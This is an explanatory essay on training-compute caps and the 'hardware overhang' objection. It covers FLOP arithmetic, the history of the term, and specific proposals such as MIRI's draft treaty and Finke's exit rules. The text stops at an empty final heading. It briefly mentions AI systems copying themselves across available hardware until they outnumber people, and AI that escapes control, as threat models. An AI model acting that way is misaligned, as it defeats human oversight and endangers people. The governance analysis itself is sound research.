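# Training-Compute Caps and the Hardware-Overhang Argument

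## Training compute, caps on it, and the meaning of hardware overhang

A training-compute cap is a rule that forbids anyone to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system with more than a fixed amount of computation. Supporters want to stop the growth of the most capable models for some years or decades, so that researchers can work out how to make stronger ones safe and governments can decide what to allow. Critics argue that a cap also sets up a sudden jump in capability. Chip makers keep making faster chips and researchers keep finding better methods, so the gap widens between the largest training run the rule permits and the largest one somebody could carry out. Whoever breaks the rule could close that gap quickly, and the actor most willing to break it may well be the least careful. This built-up capacity is usually called "hardware overhang" or "compute overhang", though the term originally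 meant something rather different.

### Training runs and FLOP

The AI models at issue are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training finds good values for the parameters. A program feeds the network a batch of text or other data, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats with the next batch. The whole process, from random parameters to a finished model, is called a training run. Using the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference.

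Almost all the work in both is multiplying and adding. A single multiplication or addition of numbers with a fractional part is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, distinguishes FLOP, which measure an amount of computation, from FLOP per second, which measure a chip's speed.

Companies train large models on clusters, thousands of specialised chips with fast links between them so that all can work on one model. The training compute of a run is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed the run achieves in practice, times the duration. Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 processor. If they achieve 40% of that speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the total is

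10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

A thousand of the same chips would reach the same total in about two and a half years. A cap in FLOP limits the combination of chips and time, so a modest cluster can exceed it if left running long enough.

More training compute lets a developer use a larger network, more data or both, and this has tended to produce more capable models. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, persuaded many people of this. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes it as more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network, and reports that the benefits of size continued where many had expected them to fade. This pattern is empirical, so it does not guarantee that the next tenfold increase in compute will help as much as the last, and poor data or methods can waste a large training run.

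### Effective compute

Hardware is only part of the story, because researchers also learn to get more from each operation. Effective compute puts the two together:

effective compute = physical FLOP × algorithmic gain since a reference date.

Suppose the largest run in the reference year uses 10^25 FLOP, and some years later better methods reach the same capability with a tenth of the computation. A run of 10^25 FLOP in the later year then counts as 10^26 effective FLOP. If everyone has obeyed a cap of 10^25 physical FLOP throughout, the best legal model is still as capable as one trained with ten times the computation using the original methods. If a violator then uses 10^27 FLOP with the newer methods, that run has 10^28 effective FLOP. This is a thousand times the effective compute of the original run but only a hundred times that of the largest legal run, because legal runs also benefit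 from the tenfold gain in methods.

These figures are invented, but growth this large could happen quickly. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that effective compute for AI development grows roughly tenfold a year, which compounds to a thousandfold in three years.

A single multiplier is a simplification. *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, notes that some improvements in method only work, or only become the best choice, at larger scales. Researchers confined to small runs might miss those, and anyone who broke the cap might find that methods tuned below it work less well above it. Better methods also reduce the compute needed to run models. Tom Davidson, who models how AI could speed up its own development, suggests thinking of a doubling in software as letting the same compute run twice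 as many copies of an AI.

### What a cap forbids and what it leaves alone

A cap restricts only the largest training runs. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, companies may still train smaller models, serve existing ones to any number of customers, test new methods at small scale and buy faster chips. Both factors in effective compute can therefore keep growing while the largest permitted run stays the same size in physical FLOP.

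A full halt on AI research goes further because it also forbids the search for better methods. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considers one such halt, a worldwide five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. If everyone complied, methods would not improve, and only gains in chips would accumulate.

A government that restricts the production or sale of chips limits computing capacity itself. A violator then has fewer chips to use, so the overhang objection is much weaker against this kind of policy. *Cruxes for overhang* makes the same exception for policies that raise the cost of compute.

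Under a reporting threshold, a developer whose training run exceeds a set amount of compute must notify an authority or carry out certain tests, and may then continue. Most FLOP figures in existing law work this way. Because large runs still go ahead, the threshold does not create a backlog of delayed runs. *Cruxes for overhang* favors arrangements closer to this one, such as safety audits of large runs, or else a cap that rises gradually, over a temporary fixed cap.

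### From many copies to a bigger training run

The term "hardware overhang" comes from a debate about what would happen just after someone built the first human-level AI. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) took up several AI researchers' argument from hardware trends that processing power beyond that of the human brain would become cheap within a few decades, and that software with human-level abilities would probably follow within another two decades, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. The weak point is the step from cheap hardware to good software. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of his and Shulman's talk, Sandberg (2010) observed that a billionfold growth in hardware capacity since 1970 had brought no equally radical gain in machine intelligence.

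If hardware is the main obstacle to human-level AI, the first such system will need about as much computing power as its builders can afford, leaving little to run more of it. If missing insights are the obstacle, chips will keep improving after they are powerful enough for such a system. Once the insights arrive, the builders can immediately run many copies, or faster or larger versions. Sandberg called this surplus computing power a hardware overhang and concluded that the longer software delayed human-level AI, the more abruptly it would arrive.

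Others emphasized different parts of this picture. Salamon (2011) stressed speed, since by the time someone has designed the software, there may be enough hardware to run it far faster than a human thinks. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) wrote that a "computing overhang" would let AIs copy themselves across the existing hardware until they outnumbered people. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defined the term as having enough hardware to run many powerful systems by the time the software exists, and contrasted this with a world in which the software comes first and powerful AI stays expensive and rare. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, emphasized new algorithms that suddenly use existing machines far more efficiently.

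In these accounts, nobody deliberately holds hardware back. One participant in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, found it surprising that a project near human-level AI would not already be using a lot of hardware, if hardware was cheap and helped. This doubt has less force under a cap, because the law then gives developers a reason to keep useful capacity out of training.

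After GPT-3, people began to use "overhang" for the size of the next training run. Andy Jones's post *Are we in an AI overhang?* of July 2020 compared an estimated $5 million of compute for GPT-3 with the roughly $100 billion a year that Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent on research and capital equipment. Jones argued that companies could already afford a model a hundred times larger, and that GPT-3 might prompt them to build one within months. The surplus was in money rather than chips, since Jones reckoned that hundredfold projects at several companies could exhaust the chip supply. Jones listed the difficulty of linking hundreds of thousands of processors as another possible obstacle.

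By March 2023, "overhang" had so many meanings that *Taboo “compute overhang”* advised people to define it or drop it. The post rejected one popular definition, that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, because how much is enough depends on how good the methods are. With perfect methods, very little hardware might be enough. The post proposed defining overhang as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. *Cruxes for overhang*, published later that year, applied this definition to caps and suggested measuring overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute. If the law permits 10^25 FLOP and a developer could use 10^27, the overhang is two orders of magnitude.

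The older usage of "overhang" persists. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) uses the example of Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters that Meta trained on about 24,000 H100 processors. Each processor can generate some 2,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) per second with a model of this size. If each copy needs 40 tokens per second, the training cluster can run 24,000 × 2,000 ÷ 40, or about 1.2 million copies at once. This overhang consists of copies of an existing model, so it requires no new training.

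Suppose a cap had frozen training at the level of this model, and years later somebody owned a cluster with a hundred times the capacity. The owner could legally run 120 million copies of the old model. The same cluster could also carry out a training run a hundred times larger, which is an overhang in the later sense. Someone who violated the cap could exploit both in turn. Developers usually scale up the network and the data together, so a run with a hundred times the compute would train a network ten times larger on ten times the data. Each copy would then take ten times as much compute to run, so once training ended, the cluster could run about 12 million copies of the new, more capable model.

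People disagree about how capable millions of copies would be together. Commenters on the 2024 post objected that identical copies share the same blind spots, and that groups of existing models had not performed like one much smarter model. Still, the example shows that an overhang can include chips that are busy all day with permitted inference, as long as their owner could switch them to training.

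Some people concerned about AI risk concluded that developers should hurry, so that the best models would always need much of the world's hardware and no backlog of unused hardware could form. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this conclusion. An AI that strains the world's computers could discover methods that let thousands of better AIs run on the same machines, and the hardware used for training becomes available when training stops. Hurrying may therefore shrink the backlog without reducing this other kind of overhang.

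### Lifting a cap and breaking it

Unused training capacity does no harm until someone uses it. *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a cap leads to rapid progress later if somebody suddenly reverses or evades the policy and AI development can largely catch up with where it would otherwise have been. In one simple model, capabilities jump back to the old trend as soon as the cap ends. In another, progress resumes at its old pace, so the cap causes a lasting delay. The post places the truth somewhere between these models but leaves open where. Catch-up growth is any period of faster progress that brings capabilities back towards the old trend.

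A cap may end for everyone at once because the law expires, a court strikes it down, or a legislature repeals it in alarm at a rival country's progress. All developers can then scale up openly and at the same time. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes the worry that such fast progress would give safety researchers less time to work with the most advanced models, and society less time to get used to one level of capability before the next arrived. A government that expects this can still raise the limit in steps.

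Breaking a cap differs from lifting it because other developers still obey it. A rogue project, whether run by a state outside the agreement, a signatory that cheats or a private group, trains above the limit while its rivals stay below. It only has to pass the legal frontier by enough to matter, not regain the trend that would have held without the cap, and its rivals' restraint adds to its lead. How much warning others get depends on the breakout time, which is the time between deciding to break the cap and completing a dangerous model. Runs above a given size also get harder to monitor by default as the world's stock of computing power grows, as *Cruxes for overhang* points out, although monitoring tools may improve too. If supporters hope to keep a cap for decades, any planned lifting is far off, so the overhang objection rests mainly on what one violator could do while the cap is still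 in force.

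## Proposals to hold training runs at a fixed limit for years

The best-known early call to stop large training runs was an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The letter did not specify a limit in FLOP or a body to enforce one, and the leading laboratories carried on training. Six months would have given chips and methods little time to improve, so the overhang objection applies much more strongly to later proposals, which would last for years or have no end date.

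### Caps with a number

In October 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a numerical limit in a report for the governments about to meet at the UK's AI Safety Summit. *Taking control* (Miotti 2025), the current version of that report, recommends a worldwide ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, which Miotti estimates is roughly the scale of ChatGPT. The only exception would be a proposed international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), where AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. MAGIC would enforce the limit on everyone else and adjust it as methods improved. A company training above a lower "danger threshold", for which Miotti gives no figure, would have to satisfy a regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. States that refused to join would face export controls on advanced chips and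 diplomatic pressure such as sanctions.

The ban has no end date, but MAGIC could build stronger systems once its researchers and world leaders had convincing evidence that it could do so safely. This exemption affects the overhang argument because a rogue project that trained above 10^24 FLOP would overtake every law-abiding company but might not overtake MAGIC, which could legally use large clusters.

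Other proposals set the ban much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI and found that four specify limits on compute. One is *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who would forbid training above 10^27 FLOP. His measures include advance approval of large runs by an authority, licences for developers and switches that can disable chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites an earlier version of Aguirre's argument as a case for never developing AI beyond certain levels, which implies a cap with no provision for lifting it. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, also starts the ban at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the figure in *Taking control*.

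In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a "Compute Pause Button", a temporary halt to training runs above a threshold that an expert panel would revise. Most of the paper is about how to make this work. Under one scheme, a regulator or treaty body gives each chip a budget of FLOP, and the owner needs a new licence to keep using the chip once the budget runs out. They would also keep a global register of chips and limit chip production.

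The most complete text is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The table lists its limits alongside those of the other proposals. All figures except those in the first row come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison.

| Proposal | Training forbidden above (FLOP) | Training licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Hardware speed forbidden above (FLOP per second) | Hardware speed licensed or monitored above (FLOP per second) |
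|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, *Taking control* | 10^24 | no figure | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none | none |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | none | 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100s) |

The figure of 10^25 FLOP for Al Ramiah and colleagues is less firm than it looks, because they discuss it as an example of the thresholds regulators propose and as a level that triggers closer scrutiny.

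Limits on computing speed slow down any attempt to exceed a limit on total FLOP. Hardware running at 10^19 FLOP per second, the maximum in *A Narrow Path*, would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, even at perfect efficiency. At Aguirre's maximum, it would take about four months. Anyone who wanted to exceed the training cap quickly would also have to break the speed limit by assembling a larger cluster than the rules allow.

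### The draft treaty of November 2025

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Their proposed treaty has fifteen articles and aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until somebody can do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other states. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the monitoring. Scher and colleagues offer their numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

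Training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total compute in advance. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run. It may use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can pause it if the model shows worrying abilities. The treaty forbids training above 10^24 FLOP, though the technical body may make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The FLOP total is the higher of the actual number of operations and the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, so a developer cannot lower it by switching to less precise arithmetic.

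The treaty sets a separate limit for models that already exist. Developers usually follow the main training run with smaller rounds of training, called post-training, which can add or sharpen abilities. The treaty counts any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training and limits it to 10^23 FLOP. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone could download many of them. The limit could prevent large modifications to those models, though no treaty could stop people from using them.

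The treaty also requires owners to keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility, open to inspectors. The rule covers chips in one place and chips that work together over a fast network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The authors picked this size to fit the training limits. On their optimistic assumptions about efficiency, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP, so a hobbyist would not cross it by accident. Reaching the upper limit of 10^24 would take two years, which would make it very slow for a violator to cross with unmonitored chips.

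By the same reckoning, a large data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours, and in a hundred days it could perform more than 800 times the computation the cap allows. That overhang would exist on the day the treaty took effect, before any improvement in chips or methods. Several companies already own clusters of about this size or larger, so the treaty depends on inspectors being able to tell whether a cluster is training a new model or running an existing one.

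### Why the cap sits below existing models

The proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP would have banned some models that were well short of the largest at the time. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

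The treaty limits training compute because inspectors can measure it before training. MIRI would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain. Nobody knows how much compute would produce a superintelligence. Scaling laws, the best forecasting tools, predict how a model's average error falls as training compute grows, but not which practical abilities come with a lower error. They also assume that methods and data stay the same. MIRI therefore calls the limit a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the methods and data available when the treaty starts, is too little to produce a superintelligence.

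MIRI proposed a limit below existing models because those models might already be close to dangerous. It did not think them dangerous yet in the relevant sense, but AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models substantially helping novices who wanted biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI had announced plans for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The dangerous level might be far above the best existing model or only a little above it. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard.

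Delay is another reason. MIRI expected the treaty to take effect one to two years after publication and cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, adding that newer data suggested a faster decline. At the threefold rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP when the treaty takes effect would match a run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP using the methods of late 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B both lie in that range, so a cap that looks severe might set developers back very little relative to those models.

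A higher cap would be easier to enforce, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far easier to notice than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. MIRI gave this consideration little weight. The low cap leaves a wider margin of safety against legal training runs, but many more organisations could violate it, since a great many can afford a million dollars.

People could keep using models from before the treaty, including those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. The best legal models would then be old ones, and a rogue project would need to improve on them to gain a lead. A run just above the cap might fall well short of that.

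### Limits on chips and research

Unlike a bare cap on training, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also regulate the growth of hardware and methods. The technical body would track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a monitored facility, and production would stop at any plant where this was impossible. The Executive Council could also limit the number of AI chips made each year, allowing for the replacement of ageing chips and modest growth. The stated purpose is to prevent a build-up of production capacity "that could enable rapid breakout from the Agreement". Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only this one and that of Al Ramiah and colleagues include limits on chip production.

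The production limit is optional, and the draft contains no figure for it. Because the council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could block it, and the world's stock of monitored chips would then keep growing while the training cap stayed fixed.

The authors considered a stricter proposal that would also destroy AI chips and the means of making them. A country that wanted to break the treaty might then need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI services, accepting that a country could then break the treaty sooner. They are confident that monitoring can make up for this, but that depends on how well inspectors could find hidden chips.

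The restrictions on research are harsher. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls almost 60,000-fold in ten years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less hardware.

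The treaty would therefore restrict research that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. This includes methods for training across scattered sites, which could escape inspection, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would classify such research as "controlled", which governments would have to monitor and share with it, or "prohibited", which would be illegal to conduct, fund, publish or teach. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. Each country would need an agency to enforce the rules, and the coalition could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such oversight conceivable. They concede that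 a handful of people exploring a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

If these restrictions held, both factors in effective compute would grow slowly, and the overhang would stay near its starting size. A project that secretly broke them would gain more than it would under a simple cap. The treaty allows only approved methods in runs above 10^22 FLOP, so a secret discovery would help that project alone, whereas under a simple cap legal runs benefit from better methods too.

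### Changing the limits

Most of the proposals include ways to change the limit as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that their expert panel lower the threshold when a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than the previous best. In the MIRI draft, the technical body tests models trained between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to see how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. Its director can change the training limits, the size of unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of restricted research at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and each Council member has a veto.

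Lowering the cap keeps legal models weak but does not reduce the computing hardware available. Each tenfold reduction makes the ratio of the largest possible training run to the largest permitted one ten times greater. A treaty that relied only on lowering the cap would restrict compliant developers more and more while giving violators a growing opportunity.

### States that stay out or leave

Members could not normally sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to states outside the agreement. Those states could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors would watch for prohibited training, though Scher and colleagues note that members could ban such rentals too. If members had credible evidence that a state or group was trying to build a superintelligence, they could respond with sanctions, then sabotage by cyberattack and, as a last resort, military strikes on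 the facilities. The same measures would apply to members that cheat.

A member may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, a condition borrowed from earlier arms treaties. It must give twelve months' notice and, during that year, either send its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to places the council controls or destroy them. Afterwards it remains subject to sanctions and force. On paper, this removes one way a sudden jump could happen, where a country builds up chips as a member in good standing and then withdraws and keeps them.

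The authors admit that such a clause would be hard to enforce, and point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention two stronger alternatives: switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence.

### How a cap would end

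The MIRI treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that members might lift the restrictions once AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend, had succeeded for years and experts agreed that its methods would work on a superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to carry out further development. Meeting these conditions could take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be enough, and they prefer a treaty that leaders can end early to one that expires too soon. They also expect that governments will have to weigh the risk of a covert project succeeding despite the treaty against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building a superintelligence themselves.

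Finke considers how states could exit a training-compute cap like MIRI's, assuming that China and the members of NATO have signed it and some less capable states have not. Finke surveys earlier arms-control and environmental treaties and reports that none specifies the conditions for declaring the problem solved and ending the treaty. Their exit clauses mainly cover a state that wants to leave while the problem remains.

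Finke recommends a five-year agreement. The members first create an organisation to work out the conditions for raising the limit. These conditions must address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social upheaval, and the members must then accept them. If they cannot agree by the end of the fifth year, they may extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The limit rises once the conditions are met, and Finke envisages a series of gradual increases.

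The conditions come later because nobody can yet write good ones. Finke considers several candidates, including a capable model that withstands determined attempts to make it produce harmful output, and one whose outputs researchers can fully explain in terms of its inner workings. None would be enough alone. A fixed end date has its own drawback under the overhang argument, because it gives developers a reason to spend the agreement's last years getting chips, power and plans ready to expand when the cap ends. Finke observes that the members might have to tighten the restrictions to cover such preparations.

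Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice. Finke derives this period from a scenario in which a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. Members should be free to train larger models before that state can catch up, so the notice period should be no longer than the construction time. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about four months, and the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt site would take twelve. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

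The calculation assumes a high cap, about equal to what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. MIRI's limit is far lower, and by MIRI's own figures 1,000 H100s would reach it in about twelve days. A state outside the treaty would not need a giant new data centre to do that, so Finke's reasoning would call for a much shorter notice period, as Finke's caveat about smaller data centres suggests. The MIRI draft has a longer one, and it would make a member that left because an outsider was catching up give up the chips it needed to respond. Members would therefore have to stop the outsider by sanctions or force.

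## The argument that a cap helps a rogue project, and the replies in principle

An overhang does little harm if the states behind a cap can stop a violator in time, so the argument that a cap helps a rogue project depends partly on doubts about enforcement. It also depends on claims about chips, research and secrecy. The full argument has six premises.

1. While the cap is in force, chip makers keep adding to the world's computing power.
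2. Researchers keep finding methods that need less compute for a given capability.
3. Lawful developers train nothing above the cap.
4. A rogue project can gather enough chips for a much larger run before anyone notices.
5. With that much more compute, the project can quickly train a much more capable model.
6. Nobody can stop the project, or catch up with it, before it does serious harm or gains lasting power.

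The conclusion is that a careless or hostile developer could take a dangerous lead more easily under a cap than if everyone had kept scaling up.

Suppose that in some future year a secret project has enough chips for a 10^26 FLOP training run. Without a cap, the largest lawful run would use 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times as much. If a cap had held lawful runs to 10^24 FLOP, the project would instead have a hundred times the training compute of its largest lawful rival. With the same methods, its model would be equally capable in both cases, so the cap would change only its position relative to others.

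How much this matters depends on the source of the danger. Some people think any model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be a catastrophe, whoever built it. For them, the world without a cap is no safer, because lawful developers there have already built such models. People have more reason to fear the cap if they think the danger comes mainly from bad owners and that equally strong AI in other hands would be a defence.

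### If a premise is false

If the stock of chips stopped growing, the hardware overhang would stop growing too but would not disappear. A cap far below what existing clusters can do, such as MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, creates a large overhang as soon as it takes effect. Growth in the stock of chips matters more when current hardware can barely exceed the cap.

If methods stopped improving, a violator would need as many chips in the tenth year as in the first. Although better methods that everyone may use do not widen the gap between the rogue run and the lawful ones, they shrink the cluster needed to train a dangerous model, which makes the cluster easier to hide. Scher and colleagues calculate that inspectors would have to lower the size threshold for monitoring clusters by two-thirds each year to keep the same assurance about what people could train.

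Lawful developers might not all stay at the cap. An exempt international laboratory, or companies working under a limit that regulators keep raising, could be ahead of the rogue project from the start.

If nobody could gather the chips in secret, a violator would have to defy the cap openly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones, and they rely on export controls, sanctions and force to deal with those. But other states would have warning of an open violation while the violator was still collecting chips.

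More compute might also not produce a better model quickly. The project may lack good data or engineers who have run a cluster that large, and after years under a cap, few people would have recent experience with training runs of that size.

Finally, if other states had time to respond, they could shut the project down, or they could suspend the cap and train larger models themselves. Lawful owners would normally have far more chips than a secret project, so they might soon overtake it. But suspending the cap would restart the race that its supporters wanted to prevent.

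### Who has argued what

Most warnings about overhang have not been about secret projects. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a well-known one in February 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement on OpenAI's website. Altman separated how soon AGI arrives from the speed of the "takeoff", the passage from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought an early AGI and a slow takeoff were the safest combination. Starting early seemed to make coordination easier and would probably slow the takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang", which would give researchers time to learn from experiments how to make AI safe. The statement also favours deploying weaker systems first, so that people do not have to get everything right in one attempt. The surplus in this account consists of chips that the industry would have built by a later date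 without anyone breaking a rule.

Opponents of the 2023 calls for a pause applied the same reasoning to the end of a pause. They argued that a sudden jump would leave researchers less time to test each generation of models, correct its faults and use it to help check the next. Raising the limit gradually would only partly help, in their view, because the hardware legally available for training would still grow faster than it would have without a pause. They also doubted that politicians would keep to a careful schedule.

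The same critics warned that a pause in some countries would move research to others. Illegal laboratories could rent chips abroad, the least cautious researchers could work for foreign employers, and governments outside the pause could invest heavily to get ahead. As in the rogue version, less careful developers gain ground, but this requires no overhang because a country outside the agreement gains by continuing its research.

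Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) treats overhang and cheating as separate risks. The paper asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today, and lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. In one, hardware and methods advance during the pause, and ending it sets off explosive progress that is riskier than steady progress would have been. In another, some parties to an international agreement cheat and drive development into covert programmes. Bostrom does not claim that cheats would benefit from the overhang. The closest he comes is an extreme case in which the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware, which would make the technology ungovernable. The danger in that case comes more from the number of possible violators than from any one violator's lead.

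Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, and overhang does not enter the paper's calculations. In the basic model, the probability of catastrophe at a launch *t* years from now is

p(t) = p₀e^(−rt),

where p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate of safety progress. Waiting always lowers this risk, and the cost of waiting is that people go on dying of other causes. A model of overhang would need another term, one that grows with the length of the pause. The paper's results on how long to wait are therefore no evidence about the size of the overhang problem.

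The clearest recent statement of the rogue version is Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026). It criticises Plan A, which is rather different from a training cap. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends Plan A in *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presented the same month. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments largely halt software progress and let capabilities grow through additional compute.

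Forethought worries about what a defector could do with all that compute. In the scenario, the world's stock of compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would take over AI research and rapidly improve their successors. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make this process about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be about 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than without the deal. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster. A process that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

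Algorithms would accumulate too. Companies in the scenario must publish new ones, and an international consortium bans those it judges too dangerous to use. A defector could use all the banned algorithms at once, while lawful developers who had read the same papers held back. As more countries and companies acquired enough compute, each would have more reason to fear that another would defect, and so to defect first.

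The fivefold factor is a forecast about something nobody has observed, and the result is very sensitive to it. Forethought also grants that how much the problem matters depends on what would happen without the deal. Making an intelligence explosion faster adds little risk if it would almost certainly cause extinction anyway, but the stored hardware could create a new danger if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion.

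### Would chips and methods keep improving?

Supporters of a pause reply that the pause would itself slow the growth of the overhang. AI companies are major buyers of chips, and they pay for much of the research on how to use them. If the law forbids larger training runs, investors have less reason to fund new chip designs, factories, power supplies and laboratories, and fewer people enter the field. Developers could not make up all the missing work at once after the pause, because many of the steps have to happen in order. Factories have to be built before they can produce chips, and engineers need the chips before they can learn to train on them.

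They add that a jump is harmful mainly if it shortens the period in which researchers can work with increasingly powerful models. If that period would have lasted only a couple of years, researchers would lose much time only if developers used up the whole overhang within months. And if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived during the pause, the pause gives researchers more time.

Critics answer that chips have uses besides training, so people would still want them to run existing models and for video games and robotics. Spending already under way would keep hardware research going for some years, and a pause would deter few people from entering the field unless they expected it to be long. These critics argue that chip production is limited mostly by factories and expertise, so a drop in demand from AI laboratories would make a modest difference. A cap on the largest runs would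 also not affect most research on methods. One critic multiplied assumed growth in chips, methods and spending to suggest that the largest run after a three-year pause could be 32,000 times larger. Part of that figure assumes that companies' willingness to pay for a single run would keep growing throughout the pause, which the other side denies.

Both sides cited the 2023 shortage of AI chips, which is consistent with either side's explanation. Supporters of a pause took it as a sign that manufacturers expand cautiously even in a boom and would be more cautious under a pause. Critics attributed it to the time it takes to build factories and to a dominant seller's incentive to restrict output.

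The demand reply works best for a ban on all AI research and development, which would remove many chip customers. It is much weaker for a cap that leaves inference alone, since owners can switch many inference chips to training. It is weakest against the rogue version of the argument, because under a low cap, existing chips would be enough for a violator even if nobody made more.

Some participants in this debate would therefore restrict hardware directly. They argue that if a large chip factory opens five years late, its owners cannot make up the lost time the way programmers might with delayed software. Such a restriction would slow the build-up of hardware whether or not demand fell.

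### Would more compute give a decisive lead?

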